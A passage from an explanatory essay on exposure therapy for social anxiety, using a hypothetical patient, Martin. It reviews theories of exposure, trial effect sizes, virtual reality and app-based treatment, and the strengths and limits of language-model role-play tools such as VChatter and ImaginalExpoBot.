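| 3 | Chat for three minutes while the kettle boils | 55 | I'll go blank and she'll leave | Asking question after question so that he never has to talk about himself |
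| 4 | Join three colleagues at lunch and tell them about his weekend | 70 | They'll go quiet and change the subject | Speaking softly and sitting at the end of the table |
| 5 | Disagree with someone in a team meeting | 80 | My voice will shake and somebody will comment on it | Apologising first |
| 6 | Invite two colleagues for a drink after work | 90 | They'll make excuses and avoid me afterwards | Inviting them by message, with an excuse already supplied |

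On step 3, Martin is 80% sure that his colleague will leave as soon as he goes blank. He does go blank, after about a minute, but instead of leaving, as he feared, she fills the gap with a story about her dog. If he had kept her talking with a string of questions, he would never have gone blank, and he would still believe that a silence drives people away. Next time he might leave a pause on purpose.

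Step 6 could go badly, because people do turn down invitations. But Martin also predicted that his colleagues would avoid him afterwards, and one who can't come on Thursday may be just as friendly on Friday. If both do avoid him, the therapist has to help him make sense of that, which is one reason some therapists are wary of such exercises.

### Why it might work

Habituation is the oldest explanation. People respond less and less to almost anything that keeps happening, as someone who moves in beside a railway eventually stops noticing the trains. If this is right, Martin's fear fades because he stays in the kitchen until it subsides and goes back often enough for it to start lower each time. A therapist who accepts this explanation will watch the fear rating during the exercise and take a drop as a good sign.

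Exposure reduces anxiety, but there is no direct evidence that it does so through habituation, according to *Development of 'learn to dare!'*, a paper on an online treatment for anxious children. How much fear falls during exposure also poorly predicts how anxious someone will be later. Habituation does not easily explain why fear comes back after treatment either, a weakness that *How Do Patients' Fear Prediction and Fear Experience Impact Exposure-Based Therapy* raises in connection with panic disorder.

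The psychologist Michelle Craske and her colleagues proposed inhibitory learning instead. Their account draws on conditioning experiments, in which a harmless signal such as a tone comes before an electric shock until people fear the tone by itself. If the tone then sounds many times without a shock, the fear declines. But people keep the original association. They also learn a second one, that the tone is safe, and the two compete whenever the tone sounds, as *Maximizing expectancy violation and exposure outcomes in patients with PTSD* describes. Martin would keep his old expectation that conversation is dangerous, and the success of treatment would depend on how often the newer one overrode it.

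What drives the new learning, on this account, is surprise, which researchers call expectancy violation. A standard formula from conditioning research, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, shows why surprise should matter. In a simplified form, with $V$ for how strongly a person expects the bad outcome (from 0 to 1), one experience changes the expectation to

$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha(\lambda - V)$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 if the bad outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ is the speed of learning. Say $\alpha$ is 0.3. If Martin is 80% sure that his colleague will leave and she stays, his expectation falls from 0.80 to 0.56. If he tries something he considers only 20% likely to go wrong, and it goes fine, his expectation falls from 0.20 to 0.14. The frightening exercise teaches him four times as much. The formula leaves something out, because it has a single expectation that goes up and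 down, while in Craske's account the old one survives alongside the new.

Expectancy violation is a plausible mechanism, but the direct evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. Gromer, Hildebrandt and Stegmann (2023) wrote in *The Role of Expectancy Violation in Extinction Learning* that causal evidence for the model's assumptions "remains elusive", so they ran an experiment that varied the size of the surprise.

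David Clark and Adrian Wells published a third account in 1995, specifically about social anxiety. They argued that a socially anxious person turns their attention inward as soon as a conversation begins. Martin notices his hot face, pictures himself red and stammering, and assumes that his colleague sees the same thing. Because he is monitoring himself, he misses her smile. Safety behaviours stop him from testing his beliefs, and afterwards he searches the conversation for mistakes.

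Their treatment, a form of cognitive therapy, relies on behavioural experiments. *Efficacy of Behavioral Experiments in Cognitive Therapy for Social Anxiety Disorder* (Clément, Lin and Stangier, 2019) describes the sessions. In the first few, patients work out how the model applies to them, practise turning their attention outward, and watch themselves on video to compare how they imagine they look with what other people see. About ten sessions of experiments follow. For each experiment, the therapist and patient choose an expectation to test, decide what the patient will do, and pick a suitable place outside the therapy room. To an onlooker this would look much like exposure, but the experiment succeeds if a belief changes, and the patient doesn't have to wait for fear to fall.

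Clark, Ehlers and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive therapy versus exposure and applied relaxation in social phobia*, randomly assigned 62 patients to cognitive therapy, exposure combined with relaxation training, or a waiting list. Patients in both treatments improved more than those on the waiting list, and cognitive therapy reduced social anxiety more than exposure with relaxation did. The result doesn't settle which explanation is right. Clark had helped devise the cognitive therapy being tested, and relaxation may have weakened the other treatment by giving patients a new way to control their fear, much like a safety behaviour.

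### Whether to climb the ladder in order

These accounts lead to different advice. If exposure works through habituation, Martin should start at step 1, repeat it until it bores him, and only then move up. Variety would slow him down, and surprises would be unhelpful because they raise fear again.

Inhibitory learning theory gives reasons not to follow the steps in strict order. Martin learns little from the low steps because he half expects them to go well. A strict order may also teach him that he is safe only in situations he has prepared for, and encounters with his colleagues won't come in order of difficulty. A therapist who accepts this account might have him do step 2, then step 5, then step 3, in different rooms and with different people. Variety matters because people tend to tie new learning to the place where it happened, and fear can return elsewhere. Chowdhury and Khandoker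 (2023), in *The gold-standard treatment for social anxiety disorder*, therefore recommend exposure in several settings to prevent relapse. They also cite three studies in which occasional bad outcomes during exposure helped prevent fear from returning. If this carries over to social life, an occasional rebuff may help Martin in the same way.

Clark and Wells put less weight on the order of situations than on whether a situation tests the belief that keeps the fear going. If Martin believes that people despise anyone who hesitates, ten fluent greetings will not weaken that belief, but one deliberate silence might. Surprise matters here too, but only if it contradicts a specific belief of his.

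The best argument for a graded order is that a patient who starts with step 5 may not come back for step 2. The case for mixing the steps also rests more on theory and conditioning experiments than on trials with socially anxious patients. A sensible compromise is to use the ladder to choose a first step that the patient will take, and to depart from its order soon afterwards.

### How large the effects are

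Researchers usually report the effect of treatment as a standardised mean difference (SMD), which puts trials with different questionnaires on one scale:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\text{average score with treatment} - \text{average score in the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

In *Comparative effectiveness of non-pharmacological interventions for social anxiety disorder in adults*, Xiong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) combined 104 randomised trials with 10,708 participants in a network meta-analysis, which uses indirect as well as direct comparisons. For example, if some trials compare CBT with a waiting list and others compare relaxation with a waiting list, researchers can estimate how CBT compares with relaxation. Higher scores mean more anxiety, so a negative standardised mean difference (SMD) favours the treatment.

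Cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) had a standardized mean difference (SMD) of −0.80 (95% confidence interval −0.92 to −0.68). At that effect size, a randomly chosen treated person would be less anxious than a randomly chosen untreated person about 71% of the time. The SMD was −0.71 for virtual reality exposure, −0.68 for social skills training, −0.67 for self-help reading and −0.47 for relaxation. The intervals for CBT, virtual reality, social skills and reading overlap a good deal, so their ranking means little.

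The comparison group in this analysis pools waiting lists, placebo treatments and usual care. Treatments tend to look better against a waiting list than against a credible alternative, partly because people who are waiting have no reason to expect improvement. Xiong and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate at best, and judged 29 of the 104 trials to be at high risk of bias. They used the earliest measurement after treatment, so their figures don't show how long the benefit lasts. They also didn't estimate the effect of in vivo exposure alone. Their CBT category covers treatments centered on both exposure and work on beliefs, so we can't credit the whole 0.80 to exposure.

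An earlier network meta-analysis, by Mayo-Wilson and colleagues in 2014, covered 101 trials of psychological treatments and drugs. According to Clément and colleagues, Clark and Wells' individual therapy and a related individual form of CBT had the largest effects. But the effect of the Clark and Wells treatment varied by country. Compared with no treatment, the SMD was −1.56 in English trials and −0.97 in German and Swedish ones.

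Clément and colleagues suspect that the German and Swedish therapists ran too few behavioural experiments. Sessions in the English trials lasted 90 minutes, long enough to run experiments outside the building, while most of the others lasted 50. In one large German trial, therapists recorded an average of 1.7 experiments per patient across 165 completed treatments, although the manual recommended six. The explanation fits these figures, but the group that developed the therapy also ran the English trials, and its members may have been better at it or keener on it.

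All of these results come from questionnaires that measure fear and avoidance. A person who becomes less afraid of company will probably spend more time with other people, but a lower score doesn't show that they have.

### When the situation is simulated

If a simulated conversation reduced fear as well as a real one, an assistant could provide much of the treatment itself. Virtual reality is the best-studied form of simulation, and three small trials compared it with both in vivo exposure and a waiting list. Chowdhury and Khandoker list 75 participants in the trial for fear of public speaking by Anderson and colleagues (2013), 59 in the trial by Bouchard and colleagues (2017) and 55 in the trial by Kampmann and colleagues (2016).

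In all three trials, people who practised in virtual reality ended up less anxious than those on the waiting list, with effects of 0.76, 1.53 and 0.61 respectively (positive numbers favour virtual reality). The comparisons with in vivo exposure are harder to interpret. Chowdhury and Khandoker give −0.61 for Anderson, 0.56 for Bouchard and −0.55 for Kampmann, without explaining the signs. Bouchard's patients did better with virtual reality, so the negative figures presumably favour in vivo exposure. That is hard to reconcile with the review's conclusion that no trial showed virtual reality to be inferior. *Virtual reality in treatment of psychological disorders* (Ghorayeb, Kalahasthi and Hosseini-Kamkar, 2026) also records the Anderson and Kampmann results as ties. With about 20 people in each group, though, the margin of error on such a difference is roughly ±0.6, so any of these three results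 could be mostly chance.

Kampmann's in vivo group improved on a wider range of measures than the virtual reality group, including fear of negative evaluation, depression and quality of life. One likely reason is that her trial, unlike the other two, tested exposure without any work on beliefs. Patients may apply what they learn at a virtual party to real ones when a therapist helps them draw conclusions from it, but Kampmann's virtual reality patients had to do this on their own. Another possible reason is that a virtual human can't think less of anybody, so talking to one leaves the central fear largely untested, whereas a real stranger could disapprove. The trial was not designed to separate these explanations, and both may be true.

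There are too few trials for pooling them to help much. Morina, Kampmann and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analysis of virtual reality exposure therapy for social anxiety disorder*, re-examined an earlier meta-analysis that had reported 22 studies. They found that it had counted two trials twice and included others that were too small or hardly used virtual reality, which left 12 studies, six of them randomised. Virtual reality had a large effect compared with a waiting list and did not differ significantly from in vivo exposure. Ghorayeb and colleagues cite another meta-analysis that found a small advantage for in vivo exposure in social anxiety specifically.

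The Danish SoREAL trial was meant to give a firmer answer. Arnfred, Zeka and colleagues (2025), in *Group Cognitive Behavioral Therapy With Virtual Reality Exposure Versus In-Vivo Exposure*, aimed to recruit 302 patients at ordinary outpatient clinics but enrolled 177, 150 with social anxiety disorder and 27 with agoraphobia. Everyone attended group CBT, and the exposure sessions used either 360-degree films shown through a headset or real exercises, such as making small talk with other patients and asking the receptionist for directions.

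Anxiety fell by 11.3 points out of 100 in the virtual reality groups and by 12.0 points in the others, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.61). The treatments may still differ in effectiveness, because the confidence interval for the difference (about −6 to +4 points) extends past the smallest difference the researchers considered clinically relevant, which is a little under 5 points on this scale. About a third of the scores were also missing at the end of treatment, and nearly half at the one-year follow-up.

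SoREAL's design limits what it could show about simulation. Both groups had in vivo exposure as homework and one outing with real exercises, so no patient relied on the headset alone, and the trial compared virtual and in vivo exposure only as part of a session. The manuals called for 360 minutes of this exposure, but the virtual reality groups averaged 85 minutes and the in vivo groups 121.

After the pandemic lockdown, the clinics decided not to continue. Staff had seen patients struggle to concentrate on a film while sitting in a room full of people. They also objected that patients couldn't converse with anyone in the films, when conversation was what many of them feared most. Arnfred and colleagues suggest avatars driven by language models as one remedy. Language models can reply to what a patient says, so the results for these films may not apply to rehearsal with an assistant.

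A simulation doesn't have to be elaborate to work. Azimisefat and colleagues randomly assigned 51 Iranian adolescents with social anxiety disorder to CBT with virtual reality, CBT with imaginal exposure, or a waiting list. The virtual reality group entered a shop, a party, a conference and a seminar, where characters gave pre-programmed responses. The imaginal group repeated their worries aloud and wrote three to five sentences in which their fears came true, then read them out several times. Social anxiety was lower in the imaginal group than in the virtual reality group after treatment (d = 0.87) and three months later (d = 0.73), the opposite of what the researchers expected. Fear of negative evaluation did not differ significantly between the two groups.

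Perhaps a scene that a teenager writes about their own classroom is closer to what they fear than a ready-made seminar. But each group had only 17 people, the first author delivered the therapy, and the analysis left out anyone with missing data. The trial also had no in vivo group, so it can't show how either kind of simulation compares with real situations.

In two trials cited by Chowdhury and Khandoker, more than twice as many people dropped out of in vivo exposure as out of virtual reality exposure. A somewhat less effective simulation could still help people who would otherwise do nothing, provided they go on to real situations afterwards.

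### Treatment without a therapist

Self-guided apps are closer to what an assistant could offer, since nobody accompanies the user or checks what they did. *Safety and Efficacy of Modular Digital Psychotherapy for Social Anxiety* (Garvert, McFadyen et al., 2025) tested Alena, an app with short lessons and exercises on beliefs, attention, avoidance and rumination. The app also helps users plan real-life exposure and reflect on it. Two randomised trials compared it with a waiting list, the first with 102 young women and the second with 248 men and women.

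In the second trial, scores on a 68-point social anxiety questionnaire fell by 12.9 points with the Alena app and by 7.5 points on the waiting list (d = 0.42). The first trial had a similar result (d = 0.47). These are useful effects for a programme that takes 10 to 20 minutes a week, and users reported no more adverse events than people on the waiting list. However, the researchers worked for the company that makes the app, and the participants rated their own anxiety and knew whether they had the app.

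The waiting list group may have improved because people often join a study when they feel at their worst, and many would have felt better a few weeks later anyway. Trials without a comparison group are therefore hard to interpret. *Conducting Behavioural Experiments Using an App-Based Self-Help Program for Social Anxiety Disorder* (Schüller, Kujat and colleagues, 2026) reports one such trial, in which 33 patients received a self-guided app based on the Clark and Wells treatment for twelve weeks. Scores on the same questionnaire fell by 12.0 points, and 52% of patients met the researchers' criterion for a response to treatment, though only one reached remission. If these patients would have improved as much without treatment as Alena's waiting list did, the app accounts for well under half of that fall.

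The study is more informative about how people used the app. Of the participants, 97% finished the lessons about social anxiety, and 70% completed the exercises that build a personal model of their fear. But 61% did no behavioural experiments, which are the core of the treatment. Schüller and colleagues mention an earlier online programme in which a third of users left after the exercises on beliefs, before completing any exposure. The German and Danish records show that therapists hold back from exposure too. So exposure is the part people are most likely to skip, with or without a therapist. An assistant that helped with everything except exposure would mostly help users with what they already manage.

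Patients who did more experiments reported larger falls in social anxiety (p = 0.01) and in anxious beliefs (p = 0.03). The experiments may have caused the improvement, but patients chose how many to do, which leaves the cause uncertain, as it is for time spent on ChatGPT in the MIT and OpenAI trial. Someone whose fear is already easing will find it easier to walk up to a colleague, and a friendlier workplace could lead to both more experiments and less fear.

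The effect of the experiments is also hard to separate from the effect of using the app in general. Patients who did more experiments tended to open the app on more days (a correlation of 0.85), and attention training and days of use were also associated with larger self-reported improvement. Completing the lessons was not, but almost everyone completed them, so an association would have been hard to detect.

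The association also disappeared when clinicians did the rating (p = 0.64). People who had put in more effort may have been more inclined to see a result, or 33 patients may have been too few to show a real link on that scale. Only about 13 people did any experiments, so a few enthusiastic patients could account for much of the pattern. The app's maker paid for the research and the researchers' salaries, and one of the two lead authors worked for the company during the study.

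A randomised trial could test the causal claim by giving all participants the same app and prompting only half to do experiments. Schüller and colleagues' app sent no reminders. Some of their patients said they would have liked outside encouragement, while others valued using the app on their own.

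## Rehearsal and role-play, with people and with language models

Most patients in Schüller and colleagues' app study never reached an experiment with another person, and rehearsal might make that step easier. In his therapist's office on Monday, Martin could practise disagreeing with a colleague, then do it in front of his team on Thursday. But rehearsing word for word is one of the safety behaviours he is trying to drop.

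Therapists use role-play to teach someone a skill, expose them to a conversation they fear, or test a belief they hold.

### What role-play is for

To teach a skill, the therapist demonstrates it, the patient tries it, and the therapist corrects and praises the attempt. Rasouli, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Potential Applications of Social Robots in Robot-Assisted Interventions for Social Anxiety*, list starting a conversation and keeping eye contact as examples of such skills. Martin's therapist might show him how to object to a plan in two sentences and then stop talking. If he trails off into an apology, the therapist points this out and Martin tries again. The role-play has worked if his fifth attempt is better than his first.

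If the aim is exposure, the therapist might play a colleague who frowns and interrupts, while Martin stays in the conversation with his heart pounding. How well he words his objection hardly matters. Correcting him would probably interfere with the exposure by making him concentrate on his performance instead of on what he fears.

Martin might test a belief by predicting that his voice will shake so much that nobody can follow him. He and the therapist record the role-play, and he listens to the recording to find out whether he was right. Role-play is better for testing predictions about Martin than predictions about his colleagues, because a therapist playing a colleague can't show him how the real one would respond.

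Real sessions often mix these purposes, but the emphasis matters. Sending Martin into meetings may just get him rebuffed if he doesn't know how to disagree politely. If he already knows how, weeks of coaching could confirm his suspicion that something is wrong with the way he talks.

### Whether socially anxious people lack social skills

Psychologists disagree about how often socially anxious people lack social skills. On the skills deficit account, they behave awkwardly, others react badly, and social situations become frightening. The rival account is that they have ordinary skills but can't use them well when anxious, or that they use them well enough and judge themselves too harshly. *The Role of Social Skills in Predicting Treatment-Recovery in Children* cites studies of socially anxious children in support of each view and calls the results contradictory.

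Some of the evidence for a deficit comes from observing children. *Selective Mutism and Its Relations to Social Anxiety Disorder* describes a study by Spence and colleagues of 27 children with social anxiety disorder, aged 7 to 14, and a matched group without it. The anxious children said fewer words in role-plays with another child and approached their classmates less often at school, but they read aloud as well as the others. Reading aloud doesn't require a child to think of something to say or to reveal anything about herself. The difference could therefore equally reflect fear or a lack of conversational skill, and counting words can't show which.

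Martin's safety behaviours, such as speaking softly and sitting at the end of the table, may make him look unskilled to his colleagues even if he can speak up well. According to *Understanding Social Anxiety Disorder in Adolescents and Improving Treatment Outcomes*, such behaviours can explain what look like poor skills in socially anxious adults, but researchers have yet to test this in adolescents.

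There is also good evidence that socially anxious people underrate themselves. In an experiment reported in *Perception of arousal in social anxiety*, people with high social anxiety rated their performance in a conversation lower, relative to ratings by their conversation partner and an observer, than people with low social anxiety did. Participants given false feedback that their arousal was rising underrated themselves more, compared with their partner's ratings, than a control group did. So a person's belief about what is happening in their body can worsen their view of how a conversation went.

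Vietmeier, Tuschen-Caffier and Asbrand (2026), in *Self-Evaluation in Childhood Social Anxiety Disorder*, asked 33 children with social anxiety disorder and 43 without any disorder to give a five-minute speech to an audience of children on video. The children rated themselves, and observers rated the recordings. Higher scores are better throughout:

| What they rated | Anxious children, own rating | Anxious children, observers' rating | Other children, own rating | Other children, observers' rating |
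|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (0–9) | 3.04 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 5.05 |
| Specific behaviours, such as a loud, clear voice (0–3) | 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.52 | 1.46 |
| Not looking nervous (0–3) | 1.39 | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.99 |
| General impression, such as friendliness (0–3) | 0.66 | 1.53 | 1.13 | 1.60 |

After correction for multiple tests, the observers' ratings of the two groups did not differ significantly. The anxious children were hardest on themselves about the general impression they made, but they rated their specific behaviours about as the observers did. Specific behaviours were also where the observers' ratings of the two groups differed most (1.10 and 1.46), and that difference would have been significant without the correction. An anxious child may therefore be right that her voice is quiet but wrong that she seemed unfriendly, so both accounts may be partly correct.

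A week later, the same children gave another speech after preparing with a parent or with an encouraging sentence they had written themselves. The anxious children's overall self-rating rose from 3.05 to 3.71, and the other children's rose by a similar amount, but the observers' ratings didn't change. No group gave the second speech without support, so either the support or the repetition could explain the rise. A rehearsal that only improved people's opinion of their own performance could still be useful if it made the next real conversation more likely.

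### What rehearsal adds to exposure

The clearest trial in adults, reported in *The Impact Of Social Skills Training For Social Anxiety Disorder* (Beidel, Alfano and colleagues, 2014), randomly assigned 106 people to exposure alone, exposure with social skills training, or a waiting list. After treatment, 67% of those who had the combination no longer met the criteria for social anxiety disorder, compared with 54% of those who had exposure alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Xiong and colleagues list 46 people in the combined group and 41 in the exposure group. With groups of that size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 7 percentage points in favour of exposure alone to 33 in favour of the combination.

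The combined group did significantly better on measures of social skill. Beidel and colleagues used both patients' own reports and observations of their social behaviour by assessors who didn't know which treatment they had received. For someone who wants more human contact, behaving more skilfully may matter as much as losing the diagnosis, since it affects whether the other person wants to talk again.

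A trial in adolescents found a much larger benefit. *Optimising Exposure for Children and Adolescents with Anxiety, OCD and PTSD* (Plaisted, Waite and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial, in which Olivares-Olivares and colleagues gave 14- to 17-year-olds with social anxiety disorder exposure-based CBT with or without training in conversation, assertiveness, compliments, friendship and public speaking. The group that had the training showed a larger reduction in the number of social situations they feared or avoided, by 1.06 standard deviations after treatment and 0.95 a year later.

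That is a surprisingly large effect for one component. In the analysis by Xiong and colleagues, the effect of CBT as a whole over control conditions was only 0.80, although their trials were in adults and used other measures. Plaisted and colleagues also reviewed 29 studies and found no significant result that another study had replicated with the same method at the same time point. Herbert, Gaudiano and colleagues (2005), in *Social skills training augments the effectiveness of cognitive behavioral group therapy*, also concluded that skills training improves group CBT for social anxiety disorder. Together, these trials make it likely that skills training adds something to exposure, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

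Skills training does less well by itself. *Concomitant treatment with sertraline and social skills training improves social skills acquisition* (Bernik, Corregiari and colleagues, 2018) cites a review by Ponniah and Hollon, which found that skills training alone is not effective for improving social skills in adults with the disorder. Xiong and colleagues' analysis found an effect of −0.68 for social skills programmes, but that category includes social effectiveness therapy, Beidel's combination of training and exposure, so the result can't show what rehearsal does alone.

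Bernik and colleagues tested whether a drug that reduces anxiety helps people learn social skills. They randomly assigned 146 patients to group CBT, which included skills training followed by exposure, or to group psychodynamic therapy, which included neither. Patients also took either sertraline, an antidepressant, or a placebo. Among those who had CBT, the sertraline group improved more than the placebo group on a questionnaire about skilful social behaviour, and the researchers concluded that the drug had helped them acquire skills.

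The scores give reason for doubt. The sertraline group started worse (148 against 134.5, where lower is better), and the two groups ended with almost equal scores, at 128 and 129. Only 27 of the 75 patients in these groups completed the questionnaire at the end. CBT also wasn't clearly better than psychodynamic therapy, which didn't include rehearsal or exposure. Scores for social avoidance and distress fell by at least half in 12% of CBT patients and 23% of psychodynamic patients, a difference that could be chance.

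A few minutes of practice just before a feared situation may have quite different effects from a course of skills training. The closest evidence is a study by Tiwari and colleagues, as summarised by Plaisted and colleagues. Among 61 children aged 7 to 13 with various anxiety disorders, better preparation before exposure was not significantly related to anxiety after treatment (r = 0.15). Preparation included role-play, explaining the reasons for exposure, choosing the task and agreeing on a reward, so the effect of role-play alone is unknown.

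Preparation may still help, since with 61 children the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4. The same study found a significant association between improvement and how thoroughly children went over the exposure afterwards, but that correlation was only 0.18, too close to the 0.15 for preparation to show that discussion afterwards matters and preparation doesn't. The result is evidence against preparation being a large part of what makes exposure work.

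### How a language model plays the other person

A language model makes role-play available to people who have no therapist or willing friend to practise with. The user describes a situation they dread, and the system turns it into a scenario with a setting, a character and a task, then instructs the model to play the character. Designers can adjust the difficulty by adding people or making a character more senior, less patient or quicker to disagree. Usually a separate coach, often the same model with different instructions, plans the scene and reviews it with the user afterwards.

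It was convenient for Helen to get all this from one assistant in a single chat, but the assistant knew her colleague only from her description. It might have made him worse than he is, or had him give in as soon as she used the sentences it had helped her write. Keeping the coach and the character separate doesn't solve this problem, but it makes it easier to tell the character to be difficult while the coach stays helpful.

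*VChatter* (Zhang, Tsang and Peng, 2024) is such a system, built with GPT-4. A simulated therapist asks what the user fears and plans six days of practice, with two easy, two medium and two difficult scenes. An easy scene might involve ordering food in a café and takes about 10 minutes. A difficult one takes about 30 minutes and has two characters, with whom the user might play truth or dare. The characters speak aloud and have animated faces. Users copy the scenario into the system themselves, so they can change it if it looks too hard.

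After each scene, the user describes how it went, and the simulated therapist gives advice and plans the next one. The therapist doesn't see a record of the conversation, because the researchers wanted to save space in the model's limited memory. This is a serious weakness in a tool for people who tend to underrate themselves. If Martin reports that he rambled and sounded stupid, the therapist can't check this and may teach him to fix a fault he doesn't have. Models can now take in far longer texts, so a current system could let him rate himself first and then compare his rating with what he said. A transcript wouldn't show a quiet voice or averted eyes, though.

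Ten students, all with questionnaire scores high enough to suggest social anxiety disorder, used VChatter for six days. Their average social anxiety score fell from 57.9 to 52.2 (p = 0.005), about half a standard deviation. Their loneliness score fell from 48.1 to 45.8, and their rating of how much they avoided social activities fell from 5.7 to 4.4 out of 7.

The study had no comparison group, so these changes don't show that the system worked. The measures were also all self-reports, so a student who says after six days that she avoids people less may be describing how she feels about the next week rather than what she has done. One participant, for instance, practised asking a waiter for recommendations and said he thought he would do the same when he next ate out.

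The characters' gentleness is a problem too. Zhang and colleagues had surveyed 36 people with social anxiety, who most often wanted a virtual partner to be outgoing and gentle. They therefore instructed the characters to use gentle words even when playing somebody irritable, and to keep the conversation going if the user got stuck. Some participants liked this, but one said the characters in the difficult scenes should be harder to deal with, as real people are.

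Users' preferences are a poor guide to how gentle a practice partner should be. If Martin is almost sure that a character will be kind, and it is, he learns almost nothing. If the character also fills every silence, he can't find out that he can cope with one. Gentle partners might still be right for the first day or two, when the user would otherwise not start at all, but the system needs a way to make them less gentle later.

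Eight of the ten participants preferred practising with virtual characters to talking with real people. One felt that a virtual person wouldn't form a negative impression of her, and another liked being able to reply slowly without annoying anybody. That comfort may explain why people are willing to practise, but some may not want to move on to conversations with real people.

Some of the help VChatter offered could have worked as a safety behaviour. Users could ask its simulated therapist for assistance at any point in a scene. Plaisted and colleagues review a study by Hedtke and colleagues of 87 children with anxiety disorders, in which those who relied more on safety behaviours during exposure, such as repeatedly asking for reassurance, improved less (r = −0.37). The simulated therapist also advised one participant to think of strangers as robots. She said this helped, and it may well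 have calmed her, but it would be odd advice for someone trying to get closer to people. If she relies on it, she won't learn that she can talk to a stranger whom she sees as a person.

Interest was also weaker among people with more severe anxiety. In the initial survey, respondents with milder social anxiety rated the idea of a helpful virtual agent 6.33 on a seven-point scale, while those whose scores suggested social anxiety disorder rated it 4.74. Six people, all in the more anxious group, had almost no interest in using one and said they refused any social interaction. A simulated partner may therefore be a small enough first step for many people, but too much for some of those who avoid others most.

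### Imagining the scene instead of acting it

*Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ImaginalExpoBot, a tool designed with five mental health professionals to help people write scripts for imaginal exposure. It has no simulated partner. The user picks one of eight situations, such as a party, a job interview or a confrontation. Over 10 to 15 exchanges, the system asks about past experiences, the place, what the user would see and hear, how other people would behave, and what the user would feel. It then combines the answers into a present-tense scene addressed to "you" and turns the scene into a recording for the user to play repeatedly.

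The professionals advised using everyday details and avoiding catastrophes. This makes the exercise milder than the one in Azimisefat and colleagues' trial, where teenagers wrote scenes of their fears coming true. A recording of an ordinary, slightly tense party may be easier to listen to every day, but it may give the listener less practice facing what they dread.

Nineteen people with an average age of 20 used the tool for two weeks and completed 88 exercises, between four and five each on average. They chose parties most often, followed by job interviews and meeting a new roommate. One participant said the tool had helped them prepare for a new roommate without imagining the worst, and another said similar preparation had helped with an interview. In these cases, the rehearsal worked as a scaffold should, by preparing the user for a specific meeting with another person.

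Others found the tool less useful. One complained that "it just regurgitated what I said to it" and taught nothing about what the situation implied. A professional thought it failed to explore why a situation caused more anxiety than it seemed to warrant. This is partly due to the design. A script built from Martin's own account of the staff kitchen will contain his assumption that a silence drives people away, and nobody in the scene can contradict him. A simulated colleague could at least react in a way he didn't expect, though her reaction wouldn't prove what a real colleague would do.

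The study can't show whether the recordings reduced anxiety because it had no comparison group and relied on an exit survey. The claim that the scenes kept anxiety at a manageable level rests largely on the professionals' impressions. The researchers also excluded anyone with severe symptoms. The average social anxiety score was about 20 on a 68-point questionnaire, with a standard deviation of 14, so some participants probably had little fear to begin with.

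### Learning a skill and feeling better

Noora, the Stanford chatbot for autistic adults, is a more encouraging example, because the empathy skills its users practised carried over to real interactions. It was designed to teach, and an empathetic reply is a narrow skill that a model can demonstrate and correct one attempt at a time. The result may not apply to someone like Martin, who may already know what a sympathetic colleague would say but be too frightened to say it. If so, learning the correct answers from a chatbot won't address his difficulty.

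General therapy chatbots talk through a user's problems and suggest exercises for managing mood or worry, and their trials mostly measure symptoms of depression and anxiety. Martin would count as a success in a trial that measured only these symptoms if he felt calmer because he had given up on speaking in meetings. A trial of a rehearsal tool can also measure whether the user went on to have the conversation they had practised. VChatter's simulated therapist checked in with users each day, but it asked how the simulated scene had gone.

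## Whether practice with a machine carries over to people

After six evenings of practice, Martin might find it easy to disagree with a simulated colleague but still say nothing in Thursday's team meeting. Transfer means that a skill, or a loss of fear, carries over from practice to ordinary life with people. Noora's users transferred a skill, but Martin needs to transfer a loss of fear, and fear often returns when the setting changes.

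### What practice needs in order to carry over

The accounts of exposure described earlier imply four conditions for practice to carry over to people. Practice has to frighten Martin at least a little, because otherwise he has no fearful prediction to disprove. It has to resemble the real situation, so that what he learned comes back to him there. It has to vary, or he may learn only that one patient character is safe. And when it goes well, he has to credit himself rather than the aid he used.

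Practice with a patient, agreeable and always available partner can fail to reduce Martin's fear, because his main worry is that somebody will think badly of him. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026), an interview study, has a category for the view that talking to AI "has no relational stakes". Zhang and colleagues recognised that a text chatbot might not immerse VChatter's users enough, but they decided against virtual reality headsets because stressors such as a virtual person's gaze might make people avoid the practice. Many socially anxious people fear being looked at, so practice without it is easier to start but less useful later.

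*Treating social anxiety disorder remotely with cognitive therapy* describes how therapists who work by video bring a stranger into the call for a short conversation. They prefer this to playing the stranger themselves, because the conversation means more to the patient and the stranger's feedback is more convincing. Martin could meet this stranger on the laptop he uses for the chatbot, so the screen isn't the main obstacle. Unlike the chatbot, the stranger can form an opinion of him. To find out whether a simulated scene comes close to a real conversation, he could rate his fear while he practises. If he rates disagreeing with the character at 10 out of 100 and disagreeing in a meeting at 80, the scene may help him with wording but probably won't reduce his fear much.

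Typed practice also differs from a meeting in ways that suit an anxious person. Martin can spend two minutes on a reply, delete it or restart the scene. How much these differences matter is uncertain. Plaisted and colleagues review a study by Hedtke and colleagues in which anxious children's improvement was not significantly related to whether they faced real or imagined situations, or to whether they practised inside or outside the therapy room. But this is one correlational study, and the children had therapists to help them apply what they learned.

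An assistant could offer more varied practice than a therapist, since it can play a bored manager and a talkative newcomer in the same evening. But if every character waits for the user to finish and then finds something to agree with, the user is practicing with much the same partner each time.

### Why fear can return in another setting

The clearest evidence that the setting matters comes from animals. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes the simplest experiment, in which rats learn to fear a signal in one box. Researchers then repeat the signal harmlessly in a second box until the fear declines. When the rats go back to the first box and meet the signal again, the fear returns, although nothing bad has happened to them since. The boxes may differ only in details such as smell, walls and the spacing of the floor bars.

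Psychologists call this renewal. Mark Bouton explains in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that the animal learns to hold back its response only in the setting where the harmless repetitions took place.

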